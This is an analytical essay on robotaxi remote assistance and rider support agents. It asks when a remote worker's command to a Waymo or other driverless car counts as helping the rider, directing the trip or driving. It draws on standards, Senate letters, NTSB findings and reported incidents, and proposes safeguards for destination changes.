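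Senator Edward J. Markey's staff argue that milliseconds count when a car suddenly needs guidance in a dangerous situation, and they criticize Waymo for using slower connections to the Philippines. Waymo replies that the ADS must avoid collisions by itself and that remote assistance is not meant to prevent them. It adds that network distance matters more than physical distance, since its two American centers have the same delay despite being more than 1,000 miles apart.

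On destination changes, Waymo has the stronger argument. The difference in delay between its American and overseas connections amounts to about 1.3 meters of travel, which is trivial compared with the 134 meters the car travels while an agent finds an address. The Senate staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledge that nobody has established an equivalent limit for remote assistance.

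A destination change tolerates delay well. If the car passes the turn for the pharmacy while the agent is typing, the software can find another way, and the rider loses a minute or two going around the block. The 134 meters are more than the hundred or so that the French ministry associates with tactical decisions, so an agent who types an address is a poor means of making the car turn at the next corner. The address also has to arrive only once, since Autoware keeps a route in force until it receives a new one. (Waymo's cars can pull over if they lose contact with remote assistance, so a broken connection might still end the trip.)

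Delay matters just as little when adding a stop, until the car gets close to that stop. But if stops are 20 meters apart, the car reaches the next one in 1.5 seconds, so an agent who takes 10 seconds to add each one would be almost seven stops behind.

The ADS can also handle a delayed pull-over request, because it will look for a safe place to stop whenever the request arrives. But a rider who is ill or frightened may not be able to wait, so it makes sense for her to press the pull-over button herself instead of first explaining the problem to an agent.

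A path suggestion can arrive late and still be useful if the car is stopped. Motional says its remote interactions typically happen when the car is stationary or moving very slowly, and that the ADS checks its surroundings again at the moment of the maneuver. A suggestion would be much less useful to a car moving at 30 mph, because the car might reach the obstacle before the remote assistant had finished drawing the path.

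Delay matters most for nudges and remote driving, so operators keep speeds low. Waymo's shoulder tool moves a car at 2 mph, so the car travels only about 22 centimeters in 250 milliseconds. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car would travel 1.3 meters during a 300-millisecond delay, enough to hit a bollard that the remote worker saw too late. Tesla has not disclosed its actual delay.

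## Telling help for the rider from direction of the vehicle

Suppose two support agents each send a car to the same pharmacy, one because her rider asked and the other because she heard her rider coughing and decided that he needed medicine. Both cars receive the same command, and each ADS drives its route in the same way. But only the first agent has helped her rider, because the second rider did not choose the destination.

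Technical standards barely distinguish these two trips, because they were written mainly to separate driving from everything else. The five questions below combine distinctions made for other purposes in several standards and official papers, and they apply to one command at a time.

### Five questions about a command

1. Who asked for the change: the rider, the ADS, the operator, or an outsider such as the police?
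2. Did it alter the car's goal, its path or its motion?
3. Could the ADS refuse it?
4. Did the agent relay the rider's choice or replace it?
5. Did a car that could not proceed need it to get moving again?

Goal, path and motion roughly match SAE International's strategic, tactical and operational levels. The question about a stuck car also comes from SAE, which treats remote assistance as a way to let a trip continue. The question about refusal comes from *Remote Driving* (2023), advice to the UK government from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales.

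*A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization MITRE, sorts remote assistance into three types, partly by who starts the exchange. In an approval, the car proposes options and a person picks one. In an input, the car asks for help and the person supplies the answer, for example by drawing a route around a double-parked vehicle. In a request, the person starts the exchange, for example to change the destination because the rider asked.

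The question of whether the agent is relaying the rider's choice or replacing it has the least basis in the standards, which seem to rest on the assumption that whoever sets a destination is entitled to set it. But this question may matter most to the rider.

These factors can't be added into a single score because they measure different things. How close the agent came to driving depends on what her command altered and whether the ADS could refuse it. Whether she was serving the rider depends on who asked for the change and whose choice won. An agent can override a rider completely without doing any driving, and a remote driver can take a rider exactly where he wants to go. Whether the car was stuck affects only how good a reason the agent had, so an agent who steers a stuck car out of a freeway lane is still driving it.

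### Where the standards put a new destination

BSI classes both helping the vehicle and helping the rider as remote assistance. A note to its 2023 definition covers "revised goals and/or tasks" for the ADS as well as support for the people in the car. The pharmacy's address looks like a revised goal, and the phone call that led to it looks like support for an occupant. BSI's notes don't include SAE International's exception for choosing a destination, so both pharmacy agents appear to be remote assistants under BSI's vocabulary.

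BSI's 2022 definition required remote assistance to be "event-driven". The 2023 edition dropped that condition, so an agent who acts without a prompt can now qualify. It also added that remote assistance excludes immediate safety-critical interventions, and it refers readers to the Law Commission for the line between assisting and driving.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group affiliated with SAE, describes remote assistance more narrowly. Its *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (SAE International, 2023) describes it as guidance, suggestions or recommendations to a vehicle, "without direct control of the vehicle". According to AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, this description excludes dispatching, as J3016 does, and also customer support and remote monitoring.

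Under the AVSC's definitions, the rider's request to go to a pharmacy starts as customer support and becomes dispatching when the agent enters the address. It is never remote assistance, so the best practice does not cover it. The consortium's newer guidance, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), is about training remote assistants and presumably does not cover rider support agents either.

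Developers had an interest in where the AVSC drew this boundary. Interiano told Senator Markey that Aurora "led the charge" to define remote assistance as distinct from remote control. But a developer that relies on the AVSC's definition cannot easily blame an assistant for a crash. Koopman, who has argued that all robotaxis have remote drivers, told AutoVision News that the document was useful because it makes remote assistants responsible for no safety-critical function. The vehicle itself therefore keeps full responsibility for safe operation.

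ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2025), a standard on remote support for low-speed automated vehicles, leaves out destinations. It covers remote assistance and limited remote driving, but only for operational and tactical functions, and it "does not apply to strategic functions". The standard is for vehicles on predefined routes, such as shuttles, which have few destinations to choose from. The exclusion limits the scope of the standard and does not mean that a new destination can never be remote support.

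Rudin and colleagues list "changing the destination" both as a task of rider and customer support and as one of the requests that remote assistants make to a car. This looks inconsistent, because they define remote assistance as excluding interactions with passengers. The most likely explanation is that talking with the rider counts as support and sending the command to the car counts as assistance, though one agent may do both within a minute.

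The MITRE team gathered data at two operations centers and drew on staff experience at other companies. Its list suggests that rider support agents at one or more companies do change destinations, but it does not show that Waymo's agents can.

An operator could truthfully say that its remote assistants never choose destinations if it uses the AVSC's definition and gives that power to a different team. Anyone investigating a redirected trip should therefore ask who could send the command, whatever the operator calls the job.

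### When advice becomes control

The Law Commission treats a person as a driver if they steer, brake, release a brake, accelerate, or monitor the vehicle or the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention". A person who only advises an authorized vehicle to make a maneuver, and does not monitor it in this way, is a remote assistant. The Commission received 41 responses to its proposals, and only a narrow majority agreed with its definition of a driver.

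The argument starts with ordinary driving, where an instructor who only gives advice is not the driver, and neither is a marshal who waves a truck backward into a yard. By the same reasoning, a person can advise an automated driving system (ADS) without driving the car. A support agent who gives the car an address is even less involved in the driving than the instructor or the marshal, because she doesn't comment on it.

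Developers of automated vehicles disagreed about whether advice and control differ as much in software as they do between two people. The Academy of Robotics argued that a remotely driven vehicle always carries out the trajectory it receives, whereas advice gives the software one more option to weigh. Oxbotica replied that modern drivers do not control their cars directly either, because electronics sit between the pedal and the brakes. In its view, even a person behind the wheel is in a sense advising the car.

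Oxbotica's point weakens an argument operators often make, that a person isn't driving if the ADS can reject their instructions. If a human driver steers at a brick wall, an automatic emergency braking system may overrule him and stop the car, but that doesn't make him only an adviser. So an ADS's ability to reject an instruction is good evidence, but not conclusive evidence, that the person sending it isn't driving.

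The test judges an instruction's force only by whether the car can reject it. This works even less well for destinations, because an ADS will accept almost any address it can reach. Typing an address would then count as more controlling than drawing a path around a van. That makes no sense as an account of driving, though it is a reasonable account of who decides where the rider ends up.

The Commission accepted that advice and control can be hard to separate, and called the difference "a matter of fact and degree" for a court to decide in each case. It was firmer about people who watch screens. Someone who watches to plan routes or look after passengers is not driving, but someone who watches to prevent a crash may be driving even before they touch anything. Any input that makes the car change speed or direction can be enough to count as intervening, even if it isn't steering or braking.

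In that last sentence, the Commission was describing immediate, safety-critical interventions. Entering the pharmacy's address is neither, so the sentence doesn't cover it, even though the address makes the car turn left. But if the operator had told the agent to watch the road and end the trip whenever the car failed to detect a cyclist, she would be a driver under the Commission's definition, using the "end trip" button in place of a brake pedal.

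Because the line between remote assistance and remote driving is hard to draw, the Law Commission advised the government to make less depend on it. It recommended that one licensed organization should be responsible for both, and that penalties should not generally depend on which of the two a worker was doing. It did not rule on any driverless taxi service.

### Six interventions compared

The table applies the five questions to commands an agent might send during a ride. The answers are for the usual version of each case.

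| What the agent does | Who asked? | What changed? | Could the ADS refuse? | Rider's choice | Car stuck? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters an address the rider dictates | Rider | Goal | Only if it cannot serve the address | Relayed | No | Help for the rider |
| Ends the trip early somewhere the rider did not choose | Operator | Goal | It picks the spot; no operator describes it insisting on finishing the trip | Replaced | No | Direction without driving |
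| Sends the car to a police station or depot | Operator or police | Goal | Only if it cannot serve the address | Replaced | No | Direction without driving |
| Makes the car pull over | Rider or operator | Motion; the goal may stay | It can usually wait for a safe spot | Depends on who asked | Sometimes | Help or direction; close to driving if the stop is immediate |
| Suggests a path around a blockage | ADS | Path | Yes, at most operators | Unchanged | Yes | Advice to the ADS |
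| Moves the car directly | ADS or operator | Motion | Little, if at all | Usually unchanged | Usually | Driving, with some doubtful cases |

#### An address the rider dictates

If the rider reads out the pharmacy's address and the agent types it in, the rider has chosen the destination and the agent is only doing what the rider could have done in the app.

Real requests are often looser. If a rider asks for "the nearest pharmacy that's still open", the agent has to choose a branch, and may pick one the rider would have avoided. She has then made part of the choice herself. If she names the branch and the rider agrees before she sends the command, the rider has made the choice.

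A parent who calls to redirect a 15-year-old's ride is a harder case. The agent relays the account holder's choice, but if the teenager wanted to go on to a friend's house, the agent also overrides the rider's choice. The test does not determine whether the parent has the right to override the teenager, but an investigator who applies it will not record the call as a request by the rider.

#### A trip that ends early

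In July 2026, Waymo staff saw two riders in San Mateo, California, apparently shooting from the car and called 911. A police spokesperson quoted in Stumpf's *Don't Get Too Rowdy In A Waymo, Kids* said Waymo staff were able to "disable the vehicle" and told the riders that the car was having trouble, which gave officers time to get into position. The riders were 15-year-olds with a toy that fires gel beads. IBTimes UK's *Can Your Robotaxi Snitch on You?* reports that the car waited in a parking lot until police arrived, some with weapons drawn.

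This counts as directing the vehicle because the operator started the intervention, the teenagers' trip ended somewhere they had not chosen, and the car was not stuck until Waymo's staff made it so. The ruse also kept the riders from knowing that anyone had overridden them. According to the available accounts, nobody drove the car remotely.

It is unclear what command the staff sent. The spokesperson said "disable," which could mean that the staff ended the trip in the ordinary way or that they prevented the car from moving again. When staff end a trip, the ADS still determines where the car stops, but once they immobilize the car, the ADS has no further driving decisions to make.

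Waymo's intervention can count as direction and still be justified. Its staff thought they were watching people fire a weapon from a moving car, and a human taxi driver might well have stopped too. Some online commenters accused robotaxis of "abducting people and handing them over to police", while others replied that taxi and bus passengers have always had someone observing them. The two groups disagreed about whether Waymo had good reason to override the riders' choice, but both could accept that it had done so.

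#### A police station or a depot

The routing software treats a police station like any other address, so the command to go there is the same whoever chooses it. If a rider asks to go there because another car is following her, the agent is relaying her choice. If the agent sends the car there on suspicion that the rider has committed a crime, the agent is deciding where to deliver him. In San Mateo, the officers went to the car instead of having it sent to them.

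Sending an empty car to a depot is simpler, because there is no rider whose choice the agent could replace. If a rider on board expected to go home, the trip to the depot is a serious diversion, even if the operator has an innocent reason such as a dirty sensor.

Sleeping riders complicate this because they are no longer making choices. The Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) describes a man who fell asleep on a six-minute ride. A Waymo agent tried repeatedly to wake him over the speakers and then called 911, and firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the trip ended. The agent did not redirect the car, and the destination remained the rider's last known choice.

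An agent could instead send a sleeping rider to a hospital, which would presumably help if he were having a heart attack. But emergency services in Austin recorded 99 calls about sleeping riders in Waymo's first nine months there, and only about 3% of such calls end with a trip to the hospital. If agents had redirected all 99 riders, roughly 96 would have been taken to a hospital unnecessarily. Calling 911 ties up crews, but it lets someone examine the rider before anyone decides to move him.

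#### A request to pull over

An agent who passes on a rider's request to stop is helping the rider. The case of a Waymo rider whose car circled a parking lot is less clear, because an agent contacted him first. He plainly wanted the circling to stop, and according to Fox Business' *Passenger in Waymo self-driving car gets stuck circling parking lot*, the company said its rider support team stopped it. The car then took him to his original destination, just over five minutes late, so the agent had changed the car's motion to serve the goal he had already chosen.

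How abruptly the car stops also matters. A minimal risk maneuver is the move that brings a car to a minimal risk condition. TRL, a British transport research organization, told the Law Commission that if requesting this maneuver works as a simple emergency stop, "advising" it would look very similar to braking. The agent has asked for a stop if the ADS finds a legal space and pulls in half a minute later, but if the wheels lock as soon as she clicks, it is hard to say what the ADS still decides.

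European Union rules from 2022, as the Law Commission summarizes them, allow a remote worker to request such a maneuver while the ADS keeps driving. That describes the first kind of stop well. To tell whether it also describes the second, someone would have to check what the ADS did between the click and the stop.

#### A path around a blockage

This is the standard case of remote assistance. In the AVSC's example, construction equipment blocks a lane and temporary markings lead onto the shoulder, where cars may not normally drive. The ADS requests confirmation, the assistant checks the camera images and confirms that the car may proceed, and the ADS follows the markings around the equipment. The rider is not involved, and the destination stays the same.

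Rudin and colleagues point out that a remote assistant adds little by approving the car's own plan, but takes on more of the judgment by drawing the path. SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* reports that Waymo's staff can also ask a car to use a particular lane. Giving the car any of this help is not a choice about the rider's trip, unless the path makes the destination unreachable.

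#### Moving the car directly

A remote worker who steers or brakes is driving, whatever the speed or reason. English courts have required very little control for someone to count as driving. In one case that the Law Commission cites, a drunk man in the driving seat released the parking brake and let the car roll 30 feet. The steering was locked and the keys were not in the ignition, but the court held that he had been driving. Some developers told the Commission that merely releasing the brakes should not count as driving, but it disagreed.

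The EU rules are more permissive about slow, short moves. After a minimal risk maneuver has brought the car to a standstill, a remote worker may ask the ADS to move it to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h, with the ADS still driving. Waymo's 2 mph (3.2 km/h) tool is well under that limit, but whether it would fit the description depends on what the ADS does during the move, for instance whether it would stop for a person who stepped in front of the car. Tesla's remote driving at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) would not fit, because its top speed is far above the limit and the worker controls the car directly.

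In most of these cases the worker does not change the destination, so a remote driver who frees a stuck car may interfere less with the rider's plans than a support agent who enters a new address.

### "Advice, not control" and its critics

Waymo summed up its position in the title of its post of February 2026, *Advice, not control*. The post's author, a former naval aviator, rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight for its whole duration, whereas Waymo's remote assistants only answer particular requests from a car. (Interiano, by contrast, compared Aurora's assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers.)

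Waymo's figures give this a good deal of support. Waymo has about 70 remote staff on duty at any time, which amounts to some 11,760 hours of staff time a week. Its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour of staff time. Even if the staff spent all their time steering cars, they could cover only a small fraction of those miles, so the ADS must be doing nearly all the driving.

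The operators can also point out that people don't say a passenger is driving a taxi when she asks the driver to take her to the station. Both SAE International's definition and the Law Commission's advice support this usage. On this view, an agent who enters an address has even less to do with the driving than a remote assistant who suggests a path.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office writes in its report that remote staff "generally do not control the steering, braking, or acceleration of the vehicle", but concludes that they "command significant power" over it. Its main evidence is the Waymo school-bus incident, in which the remote assistant never touched the controls, but the car would probably have waited if the assistant had answered differently.

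The report also points out that all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene, so nobody outside the companies can check how much the cars depend on them. Several companies said that a car may pull over and stop if it loses contact with remote staff, and Markey's staff take this as a sign that the car relies on remote workers. That inference is weaker than it looks, because a car that can stop safely on its own does not need a person for safety, although it may need one to finish the trip.

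Members of both parties have raised the concern. Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican, wrote to the Secretary of Transportation asking for an investigation of foreign-based staff, and his letter called Waymo's workers in the Philippines "remote vehicle operators" (Office of Representative Buddy Carter, 2026). Waymo would object to that name, but it and Carter were describing the same job done by the same people.

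Neither Markey nor the companies have said much about destinations. Markey asked the companies whether their remote staff only advise or may "change the vehicle's trajectory or driving path". An agent who enters a new address fits neither description well, and only Tesla mentioned destinations in its answer.

Calling the agent's command "advice" makes it sound more optional than it is, because an ADS does not assess whether the rider should go to the pharmacy.

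Markey came closest to this point when he warned about security. MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026) quotes his letter as saying that hostile actors who seized an overseas center could gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". If they could only suggest paths, the cars' own checks would hinder them. Destinations would be easier to abuse. If an attacker obtained a tool for changing destinations and sent all 3,000 of Waymo's cars to the same bridge, they would block it even if every car signaled, yielded and stopped for pedestrians on the way. Waymo might well have safeguards against this, but each ADS's ability to drive safely would not prevent it.

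Waymo's claim that its staff do not drive is compatible with Markey's claim that remote staff have power over the cars. The remaining disagreement is whether choosing the destination is a form of control. The comparison with a taxi passenger supports the operators only as long as the agent passes on the rider's wishes. A passenger chooses her own destination, but an agent who replaces the rider's choice controls someone else's trip, even if not the driving, and the rider has no driver to argue with.

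The remedies under discussion mostly address driving. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey has promised legislation on where remote staff work, how fast their connections are, what qualifications they hold and what companies must report. An agent in Arizona with an American driver's license and a fast connection could meet the first three requirements and still send a rider to a destination the rider didn't request. Only the reporting rules might reveal this, and they would have to cover rider support as well as remote assistance.

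## How redirected trips go wrong and what guards against it

There seems to be no published case of a rider support agent entering a new destination, right or wrong, during a ride. Riders have mostly complained that when they wanted the car to stop or go somewhere else, the agent could not make that happen or took too long.

That is only weak evidence that agents never change destinations. A rider who reaches the pharmacy she asked for has no reason to post a video about it. If an agent sends her to the wrong branch, the mistake should appear in the operator's case record, but the public cannot read those records. Senator Markey asked the companies about every crash or near miss involving remote assistance, but Waymo and May Mobility treated the details as confidential in their letters. His question also would not have covered a rider who arrived safely at the wrong place.

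Most of the evidence is riders' videos and Waymo's brief replies, which often conflict. Federal investigators' findings are stronger evidence, but they concern remote assistance, not rider support.

### Support that cannot act, or acts late

Waymo told Fox Business that one of its cars circled a parking lot in Scottsdale, Arizona, on 9 December 2024. The rider was on his way to the airport and said on his video that he could not get out. By Waymo's account, rider support stopped the circling and a later software update fixed the fault. Waymo did not charge him.

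Waymo had already noticed the problem when the agent called, so what the agent needed was a quick way to stop the car.

The obvious safeguard is a stop control that works without an agent, such as Waymo's pull-over button. But the automated driving system (ADS) still has to find a safe place to stop, so a car with a routing fault might keep circling while it looks. It is not clear whether the rider in this case pressed the button.

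We have only the rider's account of the Austin car that turned into a construction zone. Samuels published it in *Austin Rider Says Waymo Wouldn’t Stop Veering Into Oncoming Traffic* in February 2026, before Waymo had replied to her questions. The rider said he told the agent that the car was on the wrong side of the road.

He said it took more than five minutes to reach someone who could help, long enough for a car going 15 mph to travel a mile and a quarter. To detect such delays, the operator would have to measure the time from the rider's first words until the car did something different.

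The first agent could help prevent a failed transfer like the one in this case by staying on the line until the second agent has spoken to the rider. Waymo's January 2026 safety plan adds a prompt on the in-car screen that lets a rider mark a request as urgent. Marking this call as urgent might have sent it straight to someone with better tools.

In another Austin case, the agent's refusal is on video. Drayton reports in *‘Zero stars’* that a car carried several women past their drop-off and then stopped beside a road. When they asked support to move it, the agent said there was "no way for us to just physically move the cars".

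The riders and Waymo disagree about nearly everything else. One of the women said the car stopped at the side of a highway and the riders got out only after threatening to go live on social media. Waymo said the riders pressed a button that made the car pull over, on a 30 mph road with a sidewalk. It also said they could have left at any time by pulling the door handle twice, and that support never unlocked the car remotely.

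Both versions could be partly right. A rider who asks to get out and then watches the car drive on to find a place to stop may well feel trapped, and she may not know about the second pull on the handle. A spoken reminder about the handle whenever a car stops short would take very little effort to add.

The agent's remark doesn't show whether support could change a destination at the time. The agent may have meant only that nobody could steer the car by hand. But a new address one block away would have moved the car, and nothing in Drayton's report suggests that the agent offered one.

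Waymo has since given riders a partial remedy. In its January 2026 plan, Waymo describes a "Pull ahead" button on the in-car screen that sends the car to the next eligible stopping place. The rider sees the proposed spot first and can accept or cancel. Waymo presents the button as a way to adjust a drop-off on arrival and does not say whether it also works after the car has pulled over early.

Waymo now says riders can change a drop-off from the in-car screen as well as the app. If so, a guest without the account holder's phone may no longer need an agent to change the drop-off, although the plan's list of the screen's functions still doesn't include this option.

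The clearest reported request to redirect a car came from a passenger who had already got out. Knutsson reports in *Robotaxi drives off from airport with passenger's suitcase* that the man pressed the trunk button at San José's airport, but nothing happened and the car left with his suitcase. He called support right away, and support told him that the car was on its way to a depot and could not turn around.

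"Could not" might refer to a technical limit, that agent's permissions or a company policy. Waymo's lost-property procedure shows that someone at the company can send an empty car to a chosen facility, and sending it back to the airport curb would seem to take a similar command. Having the suitcase at the depot was little help to the passenger, who had a flight to catch. Jacobs reports in *That time when a Waymo robotaxi drove off with a passenger's luggage* that Waymo first offered him two free rides to fetch the suitcase, a trip he estimated at more than two hours, and later waived the shipping fee.

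A better safeguard would take effect before the rider calls support. The car could stay at the curb until its trunk has been opened, or the app could let the rider call the car back for the first minute or two after drop-off.

### Trips that end short of the destination

In May 2026 a Waymo car stalled about 0.3 miles from a couple's hotel in San Francisco. Business Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Car Stalls, Rider Advised to Use Uber or Lyft* reports that the support agent blamed a "huge blockage" and suggested that they request another ride, probably from Uber or Lyft. The couple walked instead, although the wife is disabled and has trouble walking long distances. Waymo refunded the fare.

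Waymo's spokesperson gave a different reason from the agent's, saying that the operations team had learned of a planned protest and closed part of the map, which halted the car. The spokesperson did not say which protest. The two explanations are compatible, but if the spokesperson is right, staff whom the rider never spoke to shortened the trip, not the agent on the phone, who may have had no power to lengthen it.

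Waymo's January 2026 plan includes a new tool that lets support agents arrange a replacement Waymo after an interrupted trip. The tool probably would not have helped here, because the second car would have been under the same restriction. Waymo says it suggests other transportation when its cars cannot reach a destination, so the agent seems to have followed company practice.

The couple needed to know earlier. Those 0.3 miles take about six minutes at an ordinary walking pace, and much longer for some people. Waymo's app already warns riders about a long walk before they request a car, and has a setting for people who want to walk as little as possible. The operator could run the same check whenever it restricts an area, then ask the affected riders where they want to get out.

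An operator can easily find this failure afterwards by listing every trip that ended more than, say, 200 meters from the destination when the rider had not asked to stop. That list would include the San Francisco couple's trip even if neither of them had called.

### A wrong answer that the car follows

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car came upon a school bus picking up children in Austin, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator.

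Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The ADS asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. One more vehicle followed it, and there was no crash.

The car had acted correctly until the agent told it otherwise. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked whether the agent held an American driver's license and whether a slow connection had shown the agent an outdated picture. The NTSB's findings make both explanations look doubtful. Waymo's agents with foreign licenses work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. A picture a few hundred milliseconds old would presumably have shown the same stop arms.

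The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

The problem goes beyond one agent's mistake. Waymo had already recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, after reports of its cars passing school buses. The NTSB has since added an incident on 25 March 2026 to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

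A safeguard has to account for one mistake being much worse than the other. Waiting needlessly delays the trip by perhaps a minute, while passing a loading bus could kill a child. If passing wrongly is 1,000 times worse, the car should set off only when the chance that the bus is loading is below about one in 1,000. If the ADS initially puts that chance at 50%, and an agent who is wrong once in 100 answers says the bus isn't loading, the chance is still about 1%, ten times too high.

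Adding a second agent who is equally error-prone would cut the error rate to about 0.01%, but only if the two made mistakes independently. Both would see the same camera images, so they might well make the same mistake. For a question like this, the car could instead wait until the bus moves or the signals clearly stop.

Remote staff have also directed cars sensibly. The NTSB found that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an agent in Novi called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb north of the crash site. The car stayed there until the police came. This may be the nearest thing in the federal findings to a redirected trip, since a remote agent influenced where the car ended up. But the agent worked in remote assistance and moved the car a short way for safety rather than entering a new destination for a rider.

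### A wrong address

If an agent enters the wrong branch of a pharmacy, the ADS will not catch the mistake. The rider may notice only when the car makes an unexpected turn or stops outside an unfamiliar shop. The trip would look like a normal arrival in the operator's data, perhaps with a second address entered a minute later.

Only the rider reliably knows the correct destination, so most of the safeguards involve asking her. The table lists the errors each safeguard would catch if an operator used it for destination changes.

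| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the address back | Misheard names and numbers | A rider who agrees without listening; two branches with similar addresses |
| Car shows the new destination on its screen | The wrong branch, if the map and arrival time are visible | A rider who is asleep, or who cannot see the screen |
| Rider accepts the change in the car | An agent's own choice; a request from someone outside the car | A rider acting under threat; a companion who presses the button |
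| Limits on each agent's permissions | A command from an untrained worker or the wrong team | A mistake by an agent who has permission |
| Logs and later audits | Repeated mistakes and misuse | Anything in time to help that rider |
| Stop control that needs no agent | A trip the rider no longer wants | The original need to get somewhere; a place where stopping is dangerous |

Reading back only the pharmacy's name would not help if both branches share it, so the agent should add the street and the expected arrival time. A rider who has forgotten the street but knows that her pharmacy is around the corner can tell that "twelve minutes away" is wrong.

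The screen is a useful second check because it works even when the audio connection is poor. Waymo's in-car screens already show the arrival time and destination details, and can show them in Spanish or Chinese to match the language of the phone used to book. That could help a rider who struggles with the agent's English. A blind rider needs the car to speak the new address aloud, and a deaf rider who has used chat needs to see it on the screen.

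When "Pull ahead" is used for small moves, the rider already reviews the new spot before the car sets off. An operator could extend this step to any destination an agent enters. The car would keep its old destination until the rider accepted the new one. This would add a short delay, which matters little for a trip across town but more when the car has to turn at the next corner.

### Disputes over who may choose

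Sometimes the agent enters the address the caller gave, but the caller should not have chosen the destination. The rider and the account holder may want different things. For example, a man might book a car for his mother and then call to send her to his house when she wants to go home.

The agent can ask the rider through the car's speakers whether she accepts the new destination. If she refuses, a sensible rule would let the account holder decide whether to pay for more travel, but not send an adult somewhere against her wishes. Anyone in the car should be able to stop it. Setting a rule for children is harder. In California, Waymo requires minors to ride with an adult account holder, so a dispute between a parent elsewhere and a teenager riding alone should arise only where Waymo permits such rides.

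An account holder may not need an agent to redirect the car, because the app also allows destination changes. Careful call center procedures don't cover changes made in the app. Showing the change on the car's screen helps in either case, because the person on board sees it no matter who made it.

A caller may also pretend to be the rider. The agent's best evidence is where the call comes from. A call through the car's button shows that the caller is in the car, while a call from a phone shows only that the caller has the phone or knows the number to dial.

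Personal details are weak evidence that a caller is the rider. Waymo's cars greet the rider by first name, show the name on a screen inside and display the rider's initials on the roof unless the rider picks other letters, so anyone standing at the curb could learn the name and initials. An agent who receives a request by phone can confirm it by calling into the car, which also protects a rider whose phone has been stolen.

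Requiring the rider to accept a new destination from inside the car would stop most impostors, but a rider who is asleep or seriously ill cannot do that. In that case, the safest default is to keep the last destination the rider chose, unless emergency services want the car somewhere else.

### A rider who needs the car to keep moving

Stopping the car is the wrong response when the danger is outside it, though it is reasonable for nearly every other failure. If another car is following the rider, the rider may be far safer moving at 30 mph than stopped at the curb.

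Under Waymo's plan for unsafe situations outside the car, the rider can signal an urgent need for help or sound the horn, and staff can call 911. The car can also play recorded warnings through its outside speakers, including one that tells people to stop because the authorities are on their way. Waymo can route other cars away from the area. The plan does not mention sending a threatened rider to a safer address.

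A frightened rider may not manage to type a new address into the app. If the operator lets its agents change destinations, they could help most in this situation. The agent could offer to send the car to a police station or a busy hotel entrance and call 911 while it drives there. A yes-or-no question such as "Do you want the car to keep going?" is quick to answer and reveals little to anyone listening.

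No command to the car helps while people are standing in front of it, as in the San Francisco case that Jalopnik described. The ADS should not drive into them, and a support agent should not be able to make it do so. The agent can call the police and have the new address ready for when the road clears.

An agent has to judge threats inside the car differently. If one passenger is attacking another, Waymo's policy of ending the trip gives the victim a chance to get out, provided the car stops somewhere safe. But any rider, including the attacker, can use the pull-over button, and riders can also cancel a pull-over. An agent watching the struggle would need to know who requested or canceled the stop, and the screen alone may not show that.

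### Limits on agents and the TÜV SÜD audit

Permissions prevent some mistakes by limiting who can make them. Waymo told Markey in its letter that remote assistants cannot access the systems that restrict each assistant's tools. An assistant who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and must retrain before returning to live work. All assistants recertify every six months.

Tesla requires its remote operators to prove their identity with a hardware device before they connect to a car. It logs every remote action and audits selected sessions each week. At Aurora, recording starts as soon as a specialist opens the assistance tool, and Interiano wrote that the company links each session to the specialist's user ID.

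May Mobility's software blocks expired commands, and the same protection would suit destination changes well. Suppose an agent sets the destination to a pharmacy, the connection drops, and the rider chooses a different place in the app. Without an expiry time, an agent's command that arrived a minute late could undo the rider's choice.

The companies described these controls for remote assistance. Tesla's presumably cover destination changes too, because the same operators can change a car's destination. Waymo has published much less about the controls on its rider support agents.

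In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance program. After a review of several months, including a site visit of several days, TÜV SÜD confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed the AVSC's best practice on remote assistance. Waymo later told Markey that the auditors had also examined cybersecurity and whether the agents were providing remote assistance rather than driving the cars remotely.

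TÜV SÜD also audited Waymo's safety case program at the same time. The program is how Waymo argues that its cars are safe enough for the road. TÜV SÜD had earlier evaluated Waymo's first responder program.

Waymo's announcement does not mention rider support or destination changes. The AVSC's best practice covers neither, so auditors could confirm full compliance without watching a support agent handle a rider's request. The announcement also gives no error rate. About two months later, the agent in Novi gave the wrong answer about the school bus. People can make mistakes in a well-run program, so this does not discredit the audit, but it shows how little one can infer from a finding of compliance about how often mistakes happen.

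An audit of destination changes would be fairly simple to design. Auditors would listen to a random sample of calls and compare what each rider asked for with the address the agent entered. If they checked 300 changes and found no errors, they could be about 95% confident that the true error rate was below 1%. To show with the same confidence that it was below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 changes with no errors.

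### Whether enough agents are on duty

None of these checks helps a rider who cannot reach support. Waymo has not published the number of its rider support staff, who are separate from the about 70 remote assistants it has on duty. The support staff's workload can still be estimated from assumed call rates.

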